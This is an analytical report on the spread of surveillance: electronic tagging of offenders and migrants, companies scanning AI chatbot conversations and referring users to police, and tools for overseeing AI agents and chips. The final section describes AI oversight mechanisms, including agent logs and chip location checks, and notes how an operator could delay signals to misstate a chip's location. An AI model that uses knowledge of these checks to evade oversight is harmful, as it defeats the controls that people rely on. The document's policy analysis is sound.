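North Carolina ordered Torrey Grady, a repeat sex offender who had finished his sentence, to wear a GPS tag for life. Grady argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a state carries out a search when it "attaches a device to a person's body, without consent" to track them, as quoted in Bernard Brody's *Supreme Court finds sex offender GPS monitoring unconstitutional*. The justices sent the case back to the state's courts to decide whether the search was reasonable.

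Courts have differed on how much to limit tagging. In *Belleau v. Wall* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld Wisconsin's lifetime monitoring of a man who was no longer under supervision. In *Commonwealth v. Feliz* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts held that judges must assess each sex offender individually before ordering GPS tagging as a condition of probation.

The Supreme Court of Georgia went further for people who had finished their sentences. Joseph Park had received a 12-year prison sentence in 2003 for child molestation and sexual exploitation of a minor. Shortly before his release, a state board put him in its highest risk category, "sexually dangerous predator". State law required people in that category to wear a GPS tag for the rest of their lives, at their own expense. In *Park v. The State* (2019), the court unanimously struck down the requirement for people no longer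 in custody, on probation or on parole. It reasoned that they had regained their privacy rights and that the state was searching them without a warrant for evidence of possible crimes.

The ruling reduced the number of people Georgia could tag, but it is unclear by how much. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the board had put about 983 people in the top category. Some were presumably still in prison or under supervision, and the ruling did not protect those people. It also left legislators a way to restore lifetime tagging. The judges noted that other states make it part of the sentence, according to *Georgia Court blocks lifelong GPS tracking of sex offenders*, an Associated Press story on Fox 5 Atlanta. Georgia's senate set up a study committee in 2019 to consider the ruling.

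North Carolina's highest court reached a similar result when Grady's case returned to it in 2019. It barred mandatory lifetime monitoring of people who had finished their sentences and were being tagged only because they were repeat offenders. But in *State v. Hilton* (2021) it upheld lifetime monitoring for people convicted of more serious sexual offences.

These rulings did not slow tagging across the country. According to Vera, the number of people monitored in the US criminal justice system grew by 38% between 2015 and 2021. Most people on tags are awaiting trial or under supervision, and courts generally give people on probation or parole less privacy protection than people who have completed their sentences. *Grady* also concerned a device attached without consent, so it may not help people who signed monitoring conditions in order to stay out of jail.

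Immigration cases are similar. The 2025 ruling against ICE in Pennsylvania helps only people whose release conditions a judge has already set. In both settings, courts have slowed the spread of tagging to people with a clear legal claim to be left alone, but they have done less to limit how closely agencies monitor everyone else.

Judges have also asked for evidence that tagging works. In Grady's case, North Carolina's court objected that the state had not shown that lifetime monitoring prevented crimes. Jason Rydberg, who has studied the tagging of sex offenders, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that reoffending rates were similar with and without GPS. The German court also noted the lack of evidence but let tagging continue while the legislature looked for some.

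### Data protection and migrant tagging in the UK

In June 2022 the Home Office began a pilot of GPS tagging for up to 600 asylum seekers. Two months later the campaign group Privacy International complained to the data protection regulator, the ICO. On 1 March 2024 the ICO found that the Home Office had broken the law because it had not properly assessed how far the tags intruded on people's privacy. The Home Office had also failed to tell them clearly what data it was collecting and why (ICO, 2024).

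By then the pilot had been over for at least two months, but the Home Office had kept the location data and could still use it and share it with other organisations. The regulator ordered the department to update its internal policies, its guidance on access to the data and its privacy information (ICO, *Home Office*). It also issued a formal warning about future monitoring. The Home Office rejected the finding that it had failed to address the privacy risks (Trendall, 2024, *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds*).

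The regulator acted after the pilot had finished, so its action could not reduce the number of people tagged. The warning may have discouraged the Home Office from repeating the pilot, but there is no direct evidence of that. The order was better suited to limiting how the data was used, since it covered who could see the stored data and why. But it required the department only to improve its rules for using the data, not to delete the data.

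Courts ruled against the Home Office soon afterwards. In April 2024, in *R (ADL) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the High Court found that the department had breached the right to private life of people it had tagged, in part because it had not reviewed their cases when its own policy required. In May the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration cases, ruled that the tagging of Mark Nelson, a man facing deportation to Jamaica, had been unlawful.

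These cases helped the people who brought them and gave the Home Office a reason to carry out its reviews on time. But the judges did not strike down the duty to tag people facing deportation, and in March 2026, 4,392 people on immigration bail were still tagged. A requirement to review each case can reduce the number of people tagged only if officials are willing to conclude that some tags are unnecessary.

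The German Act restricts the use of data more strictly than UK law, which lets authorities reuse data for other law enforcement purposes if they meet general tests. The German Act lists the permitted uses in advance, much as Germany's road toll law does, so officials have less room to add new ones themselves.

### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. In February 2014 its Committee of Ministers adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)4 on electronic monitoring in criminal justice. It asks governments to:

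- regulate tagging by law, and have judges either make the decisions or be able to review them;
- keep the length and intrusiveness of monitoring in proportion to the offence, and review it regularly;
- take special care to avoid net-widening before trial;
- regulate by law how agencies use and share the data.

The recommendation covers all three directions of spread, but it isn't binding. The committee can ask governments what they have done about it, but can't penalise them for ignoring it. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes cites such recommendations when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, which is binding, so this one may still influence a ruling.

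There is little sign that the recommendation slowed tagging. The number of people on tags in England and Wales has more than doubled since the mid-2010s. In 2026 the UK loosened its limit on tagging before trial, even though the recommendation specifically raises concerns about net-widening at that stage. Germany has kept its numbers low, but it passed its narrow law three years before the recommendation. The recommendation also covers only criminal justice, so it did not apply to the Home Office's pilot with asylum seekers.

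### Shortages are not safeguards

A shortage of staff or equipment also reduces the number of people tagged, but it does not protect people from unnecessary monitoring. Someone in England or Wales who is waiting for a tag may still have to obey a curfew, and has no electronic record to show that they did.

A safeguard excludes people because tagging them would be unjustified, whereas a shortage of tags excludes people whether or not tagging is justified. Those left untagged in a shortage may include some who pose a real danger to a former partner. A shortage also ends once someone pays for more tags, but a safeguard limits who can lawfully be tagged however many tags are available.

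The two are easy to confuse. In ICE's programme, for example, either could explain why most people still have no ankle tag. In Germany, the domestic violence rules will start a year after the president signed them because parliament gave the states between nine and 12 months to prepare. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Schutz vor häuslicher Gewalt verzögert sich* (2026) reports that the start date also slipped by three months because the law appeared in the official gazette just after a new quarter began. The delay keeps down the number of people tagged for now, but nobody intended it to protect potential wearers.

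Germany may also run short of staff once the new rules apply. All 16 states share one monitoring centre, in a prison in Hesse. It handled about 25,700 alerts in 2025, roughly 170 for each person on a tag, and 1.5% of the alerts required the police. At that rate, 400 more wearers would generate about 68,000 extra alerts a year. Staff at the centre told the Walsroder Zeitung's *Elektronische Fußfesseln* that most of the people they monitor now have long experience of the justice system and are fairly predictable. People under domestic violence orders may be less predictable. If Germany ends up with fewer than 400 people on tags under these orders, the cause could be an overloaded monitoring centre rather than the strict legal test.

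### Would use have stayed low anyway?

Germany's lower imprisonment rate explains little of the gap in tagging rates between Germany and England and Wales. England and Wales imprison about twice as many people per resident as Germany does. If tagging were proportional to imprisonment, their tagging rate would be about twice Germany's, rather than 180 times.

Legal culture is a more serious rival explanation. A country that distrusts surveillance might write narrow laws and also use them sparingly, so the same caution could explain both the statute and the low numbers. Bavaria provides some evidence for this. In *Elektronische Aufenthaltsüberwachung in Bayern*, a study of the state's first six months of tagging, Steinke found that officials filtered out a great many people who were formally eligible, and so used far fewer tags than the law permitted.

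Practice also varies within Germany. In January 2026 Mecklenburg-Vorpommern had nine people on tags after release and North Rhine-Westphalia had ten, although North Rhine-Westphalia has about 11 times as many residents. The same federal law applies in both states, so the difference evidently comes from how much their courts and officials choose to use the power it gives them. Even Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's rate, about 0.6 per 100,000 residents, is far below that of England and Wales.

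Austria suggests that a legal culture broadly similar to Germany's can accept more uses of tagging. *Der Einsatz elektronischer Überwachung* (Auer et al., 2021) compares the two countries' laws. Austria lets people serve short prison sentences at home on a tag, which German federal law does not. Hesse's home tag also shows that German officials will use tagging for other purposes when they have a programme for it. Narrow eligibility and cautious officials probably both kept the German total low.

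The rules that start in July 2027 should help show whether the old law or caution in the courts kept the number of people tagged low. If several hundred people soon wear a tag for domestic violence while the number tagged after release stays near 128, that would suggest the old law was the reason. If judges seldom use the new power even though equipment and staff are available, caution will seem the better explanation.

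## Has the scanning of AI conversations spread to new uses?

German law sets out whom courts may tag and how officials may use the data. Companies that scan AI chatbot conversations mostly write their own rules and can change them without a legislature's approval. They scan to enforce the terms users accept when they sign up. By late 2026, scanning had also led to arrests in the United States and Israel, and Canada's parliament was considering rules on when companies should call the police.

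### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how software checks ChatGPT conversations and account behaviour for signs that someone is breaking the rules. Some tools sort text by content, while others compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.

When the software flags something, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding conversation and looks at the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal.

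In a few cases, the company gives the police a user's conversation or identity on its own initiative. OpenAI makes such a referral when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Bans are far more common. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Its figure for the previous six months was 1.45 million. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so they are a poor measure of bans for violence. Users made 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000 (about 11%).

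Someone who wins an appeal gets their account back. OpenAI describes no similar appeal against a police referral, and one would be of little use once officers had gone to the person's home.

### What the policies allow

A company can enforce its rules with a ban, but it tells the police in order to stop someone from hurting people offline. OpenAI was considering police referrals by June 2025 and described them later that year in a blog post, written after the suicide of a teenager whose parents held ChatGPT partly responsible. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* presented the post as revealing that staff might read people's chats. In the post, OpenAI distinguished suicide from violence. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, ChatGPT would direct suicidal users to professional help, and OpenAI would not report them to the police.

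American law allows companies to report threats but doesn't require it. As Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids online services to give customers' data to the government, but makes an exception when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. A company that knows of child sexual abuse material, however, must report it to a national clearinghouse, which forwards the report to the police. The law doesn't require companies to search for such material.

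OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, uses the same emergency test. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, is broader. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists four grounds on which the company may share personal data with the authorities:

- to comply with the law or a valid government request;
- to prevent serious harm to a person or to property;
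- to detect, prevent or deal with fraud or other illegal activity;
- to enforce its terms, or to protect the rights, property or safety of Anthropic, its users or others.

In each case Anthropic needs only a good-faith belief that sharing the data is reasonably necessary. On paper, this would let it report a suspected fraudster who threatened nobody. But the known referrals concern threats of violence, and the Stored Communications Act may prevent Anthropic from using the wider grounds to share Americans' conversations, because the Act's emergency exception covers only danger to people.

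### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it found no credible and imminent planning.

In February 2026 the same person, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. Once the killer's name was public, the company found that she had opened a second account despite the ban, and gave that account to the police too.

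Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, that OpenAI had made its criteria for referral "more flexible" (O'Leary, 2026). It might now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

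She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive the automated scanner should be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the account, according to oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, which cites CBS News.

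O'Leary traced the new criteria to work done with outside experts "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen its criteria before the killings. Nobody seems to have gone back to this account then, although it would have met the new criteria. Looser criteria affect old cases only if staff reopen them.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved lives. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and the police would have needed grounds to act on scenarios typed into a chatbot. But they might have had other information about the user that OpenAI lacked, and because OpenAI did not contact them, they could not combine it with what the user had typed.

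### Canada's Bill C-34

OpenAI had broken no Canadian law, which allowed companies to report emergencies but did not require it. The government responded with House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on 10 June, which covers social media as well as chatbots and would create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission. Several of its sections bear on chatbots and the police:

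- If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being (section 51).
- The commission must issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person (section 17).
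- Each company must tell the commission what criteria it uses for notifying the police, "if any", how often it has done so, which forces it told and in what circumstances (section 58).
- Nothing in the law requires companies to search proactively for harmful content (section 12).

The bill does not require anyone to report a user. A company with no referral process could tell the commission that it has none. Yet section 17 doesn't mention imminence, so guidelines based on it could recommend reports that OpenAI's test would exclude. Section 52 also requires companies to take any measures that future regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or injure. Regulators could arguably use those regulations to make police reports compulsory without a new vote in parliament.

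In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues that the bill's unclear duties and large fines will push companies to pass false alarms to the police. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* puts the maximum at 3% of global revenue for administrative penalties and 5% for the most serious offences, or a fixed dollar amount if that is higher.

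Section 51 would require the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service, which would hear about the conversation only if the user made contact. This is narrower than Neilson's claim that companies would have to refer conversations to crisis services, which might include the police. Neilson has a stronger case that software would have to check every message for signs of crisis. But a chatbot already processes every message to answer it, so the duty need not involve a human reader or a new record.

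In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, written before the new bill appeared, the law professor Michael Geist objects to the approach itself. He points out that the bill's failed predecessor exempted private messages and did not require proactive monitoring. The government had added those protections after an outcry over a 2021 proposal that would have made platforms monitor users and report them quickly to the police. Geist thinks a question typed into a chatbot deserves the same privacy as an email or a web search. Bill C-34 keeps the exemption for private messages on social media but doesn't extend it to chatbots.

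Some who wanted regulation shared part of this worry. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* called for immediate rules on chatbots, but warned against starting with reports to the police because this would raise privacy problems and distract from how companies design their products. Others thought the bill was too vague to judge. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group, told The Canadian Press (*Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work*, 2026) that its effectiveness would depend on the details.

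The bill is not yet law. A House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The loudest disputes are about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech, so the sections on police reports may get less scrutiny. If the House passes the bill, it still has to go through the Senate. The law firm Torys expects a long wait for the regulator and its rules, according to its summary, *Bill C-34* (2026).

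### Arrests in Florida and Israel

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software picked up the statements, and a human review team read them and told law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and by 30 September prosecutors had charged her under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The charge is a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary" (Constantin, 2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'*).

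Prosecutors in northern Israel have charged a 41-year-old man from Katzrin who was in a dispute with his wife over divorce and property. Zman Israel's *הצ'אטבוט שלכם הוא בכלל משת"פ של הרגולטור* (2026), a commentary published on 1 December, says he had confided in Claude and that an AI company's report led to his arrest. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife* says he asked how to deprive his wife of her freedom without bloodshed and threatened to shoot her otherwise. NEWSru.co.il's *Житель севера Израиля рассказал ChatGPT о планах убить жену* (2026), an early report of the arrest published on 19 November, named the chatbot as ChatGPT, but Zman Israel, drawing on the indictment, names Claude.

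Police searched the man's home and seized a licensed pistol. His wife told them he had threatened to murder her. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of making threats, according to Maariv's *ביקש מהבינה המלאכותית לבחור כיצד יפגע באשתו*.

Both cases would have met the test OpenAI applied in June 2025, since both users had allegedly named a target and mentioned a gun. In Israel, the pistol and the wife's statement gave police reasons for concern beyond the messages to Claude. But in Florida the published evidence consists mainly of the messages, and the woman is charged with a crime for what she wrote to a chatbot. A court will have to decide whether words that she apparently thought no human would read amount to a threat.

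### Chat records in court

Chatbot conversations can also end up in court without any scanning. A Washington Post review found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because police and opposing parties in civil cases don't have to present everything they collect. Police often read the chats on a suspect's phone after the suspect agrees to unlock it, so the chatbot company may never know the chats were read.

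Courts have not protected conversations with chatbots the way they protect a client's conversations with a lawyer. A financial executive under investigation for fraud asked Claude about possible defences, then tried to keep the conversations out of the case. The judge refused because Claude is not a lawyer and the executive's lawyers had not told him to consult it. Altman has argued that chatbot conversations should have special legal protection.

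An opponent in a civil lawsuit can seek a user's records with a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence. OpenAI (2026) accepts subpoenas from certain California courts and, where the law allows, tells the user before it hands anything over. It may object if the opponent has not first tried to get the records from the user.

Government demands have grown quickly. The figures below come from OpenAI's report for late 2024, OpenAI's report for late 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for 2026:

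| Requests to OpenAI | Account details | Conversations | Emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total rose elevenfold in 18 months, though from a very low base. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two requests for conversations in the same six months and no emergency requests.

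### The missing count

These figures cover only cases where the government asked first, so they don't include companies' referrals to the police. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell the Post how many users the company had reported. Anthropic's published figures don't include a count of referrals for violence.

The companies count the reports that American law requires. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. The lack of a figure for violence is therefore more likely a choice than a technical problem.

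News coverage gives only a minimum count of referrals to police. The Florida conversation was at least the third of its kind to reach police since August, according to a Tom's Hardware article linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). The Post found that referrals to the FBI had led to prosecutions and at least one conviction. Referrals that lead to no arrest rarely make the news, so press reports will make referrals look more accurate than they are. Section 58 of the Canadian bill would provide the first regular counts, at least for cases that don't threaten an investigation.

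### Which steps count as spread?

The three directions of spread used for tagging also apply to scanning, but the relevant population is different. OpenAI's scanner already covers ChatGPT users in general, so the group that can still grow is the people whom companies report to the police.

| Step | Direction | Function creep? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports some users to the police as well as banning them | Scope | Arguably, since a tool for enforcing company rules became a source of police leads |
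| OpenAI loosens its referral criteria | Population | No, the purpose is the same |
| OpenAI looks harder for banned users' new accounts | Intensity | No |
| OpenAI alerts parents to signs of acute distress in a teenager | Scope | No, OpenAI announced it and families choose to link accounts |
| Anthropic's policy allows reports about property, fraud and other crime | Scope, on paper | Possibly, if Anthropic starts to use the wider grounds |
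| Police arrest users in Florida and Israel | None | No, companies already referred threats of violence |
| Canada's parliament debates Bill C-34 | Scope, and perhaps population | No, the debate is public |
| A court orders a company to hand over stored chats | None | No |

The court order is the clearest case of something that only looks like spread. It uses a long-standing power that also covers letters and emails, it concerns a particular person, and it would work just as well if the company had never scanned any conversations. Police access to Singapore's contact-tracing data broke a promise, but the court order does not, because OpenAI and Anthropic tell users in their policies that they comply with valid legal demands.

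The best candidate for function creep is the move from banning users to referring them to the police. A referral can lead to jail, which is a different kind of consequence from losing a company's service. The change also came about through company policy, without the debate that a law would have provoked. One could argue that OpenAI always scanned for violence in order to prevent harm, and that calling the police is just a more effective way to do that. This is hard to settle without a dated record of what OpenAI first told users about scanning.

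Growth in the number of people referred is easier to establish in principle, but it can't be measured because the companies don't publish the figures. By OpenAI's account, its new criteria cover at least one user whom the old ones left out, so they must cover more people.

### One billion users and 1,000 killers

A scanner can be very accurate and still be wrong about almost everyone it flags. In an invented example, a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. A scanner that catches 90% of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and about one million wrongly.

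Reviewers then read every flagged conversation. With a strict test, they refer 90% of the real planners they see and 1% of the people flagged by mistake. With a looser test, they refer 95% of the planners and 5% of the others.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 900 | 999,999 | 0.09% |
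| Referred under the strict test | 810 | About 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Referred under the looser test | 855 | About 50,000 | 1.7% |

Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is dangerous. The software wrongly flags a tiny fraction of harmless users, but there are so many harmless users that the wrong flags far outnumber the 900 correct ones.

Under the strict test, human review clears 99% of the people flagged by mistake, many of whom would be writing a thriller, asking about the news or making a bad joke. At ten minutes each, reviewing a million flags would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people, which a large AI company could afford.

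Reviewers cannot find the 100 planners the software missed, because they never see those planners' conversations. They also cannot tell from a chat whether someone owns a gun or has threatened their wife. The harmless people who remain after review are those whose words most resemble a real threat, such as a person in a rage or someone frightened by their own violent thoughts.

In this example, loosening the test catches 45 more planners but also produces about 40,000 more reports on harmless people, or nearly 900 for each extra planner. A company under pressure after a massacre can easily show that its new criteria would have flagged the killer, but it's much harder to show how many other people they would have flagged. OpenAI told Canada that its new criteria would have flagged the killer, but it has not published the number of other people they would have flagged.

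Real figures could be better or worse than these. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the strict test would produce 810 correct referrals and about 100 mistaken ones, and few people would object to the test.

### Preventing deaths and protecting people who seek help

The argument for referral is that a company may be the only one to know that someone is planning a murder, and if it stays silent nobody else can act. OpenAI's employees had a warning about the Tumbler Ridge killer that her victims did not have. The oracore.dev article concludes that OpenAI should drop the requirement that a threat be imminent. The European Union already requires large online platforms to inform the authorities promptly about suspected threats to life, according to Van Dort, though it is not clear how far that duty covers chatbots.

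Mistaken referrals can also do serious harm. OpenAI has raised the danger of sending police to people who may have done nothing illegal, and Van Dort notes that a startled person may react in a way that gets someone hurt. Reports could also deter people from talking. Someone who tells a chatbot about a violent impulse may be looking for a reason not to act on it, and may be unwilling to tell anyone else. If they expect a visit from the police, they may say nothing, and then neither the chatbot nor the company can help. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to suicidal users when it directs them to professional help instead of reporting them.

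Van Dort proposes a compromise modelled on the child abuse clearinghouse. Companies would have to send serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts, rather than firms that fear lawsuits, would decide which ones the police should see. The LessWrong essay suggests that such fears explain Anthropic's new policy, since people had repeatedly sued OpenAI for failing to report users. Fear of blame gives a company an incentive to report users in doubtful cases, just as it gives officials an incentive to tag people.

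A weakness of a tipline is that companies would probably send nearly everything if they faced a penalty for withholding a threat but none for sending a false one. The experts would then receive the million flags instead of the company's reviewers, and would see conversations that now never leave the company. Whether a tipline would be better depends on how often referrals turn out to be right, which only the police can say, because they find out whether the threat was real.

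## Could tools that oversee AI models and chips be used to watch people?

Companies scan chatbot conversations to find out what users are doing. Other kinds of AI monitoring are meant to track the technology, by recording what an AI agent did, who can use a powerful model, how big a training run was, or where an advanced chip is. Some of them also collect a lot of information about people.

| Tool | Status in December 2026 | What it collects | Who holds the data | What it would take to track individuals |
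|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | Company practice | Instructions, files, messages, actions | The AI company, its customer or both | A decision to search by name |
| Identity checks for AI models | Company practice | Identity documents and account details | The AI company or a contractor | Linking the identity to a record of use |
| Checks on customers who rent chips | US law for some foreign customers | Where the customer and its parent company are based | Data centres, and the US government when they apply for licences | Checking each user instead of each company |
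| Training-run reports | Law in the EU | The size of the run and details of the model | Regulators | Much lower thresholds and a new duty to name users |
| Chip location checks | Company practice, with a US bill pending | Rough location and technical readings | Nvidia | Linking each chip to the accounts that use it |

### Logs of what agents do

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks, such as answering email or editing files, with little supervision. Its log typically records the instructions it received, the files it opened, the messages it read and each action it took. Companies keep these logs so that investigators can reconstruct what happened when an agent does damage that nobody notices at the time.

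Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to rearrange a week's meetings. The agent's log may include an email from a colleague who can't come on Tuesday because of a hospital appointment. She never used the agent and probably doesn't know its log contains her message.

Such a log could be turned into a record of people without any new technology. An employer could search it to see how much each employee had done by lunchtime, and a court could order the company to hand it over, as courts already do with chats. Removing names and messages would protect people but make some failures impossible to investigate. A hospital can't find out whether an agent leaked a patient's records if the log doesn't show which records the agent opened.

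Company practice and contracts mostly govern how AI agents are logged. A US Senate bill would direct the defence secretary to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill targets commercial models that the military already uses. Reports on how a model performs need not name the staff who use it, but the logs behind those reports often would.

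### Identity checks

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Such checks make it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did. They can also link a real name to conversations that would be hard to trace from a throwaway email address, so the company already has that name if it decides to refer a user to the police.

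Checks on people who rent computing power can be much narrower. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) proposed identity checks only for direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing for AI. They thought this would place almost no privacy burden on consumers. They noted that data centre operators already know how many chips a customer uses, when the customer uses them and how much internet traffic passes through. Operators can use this information to estimate whether the customer is training a model or serving one to the public, without reading the content.

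The US government now restricts some of these rentals. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says its new rule is meant to stop companies getting around the controls by remotely using chips in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

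A data centre therefore has to find out who owns its customer, but the test does not depend on which employee logs in. The rule could become a tool for tracking people if the government made the test depend on each user's nationality instead of where the company is based, or extended it to small rentals.

### Reports on large training runs

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, called operations. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than anyone had used then. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which covered three or four models in March 2024, according to Heim and colleagues. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission when a model reaches that threshold.

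These reports describe a company and its model, but contain no information about who will use the model. The thresholds also exclude almost everyone. Using chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days, a developer would need about 11,600 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations and about 1,160 to reach 10²⁵. Reaching 10²³ would take only 12 chips, so a threshold set there would cover university laboratories and small firms.

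Regulators may come under pressure to lower the thresholds because, as Heim and colleagues note, better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the computing power needed for any given capability. Some specialised models also need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous biological model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. The population, in the sense used for tagging, would grow greatly, but regulators would still learn about the people who build models, not those who use them.

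### Where the chips are

Checks on chips' locations are expanding faster than the other tools. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips. Nvidia wants to catch chips that smugglers have diverted, for example to China. It has given no start date.

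The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It estimates their locations from technical readings and signal travel times. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if a reply comes back within that time, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

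The result is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip meant for Singapore is not in Beijing, but not always to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru in Malaysia. By comparison, the English crime-matching scheme looks for tags within 100 metres of a burglary.

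Even a chip's precise location would reveal little about people, because the chip sits in a rack and may serve thousands of users in other countries. To follow one user, Nvidia would have to combine the chip's location with the cloud company's account records. The more immediate risk is commercial, since a supplier or a government could use technical readings to see how busy a company's data centre is. Installed software can also be updated to collect more data.

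The checks already apply more widely than they did at first. Nvidia initially offered this kind of software as an option. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* then described a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The new requirement covers neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. This resembles the spread of electronic tagging to new groups of people, except that the checks are spreading to companies.

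Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

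How much data the Act would generate depends on how chips are tracked. The draft allows inspections, written assurances from companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An inspector who counts chips once a year creates no continuous record. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them.

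### The guardrails proposed in 2024

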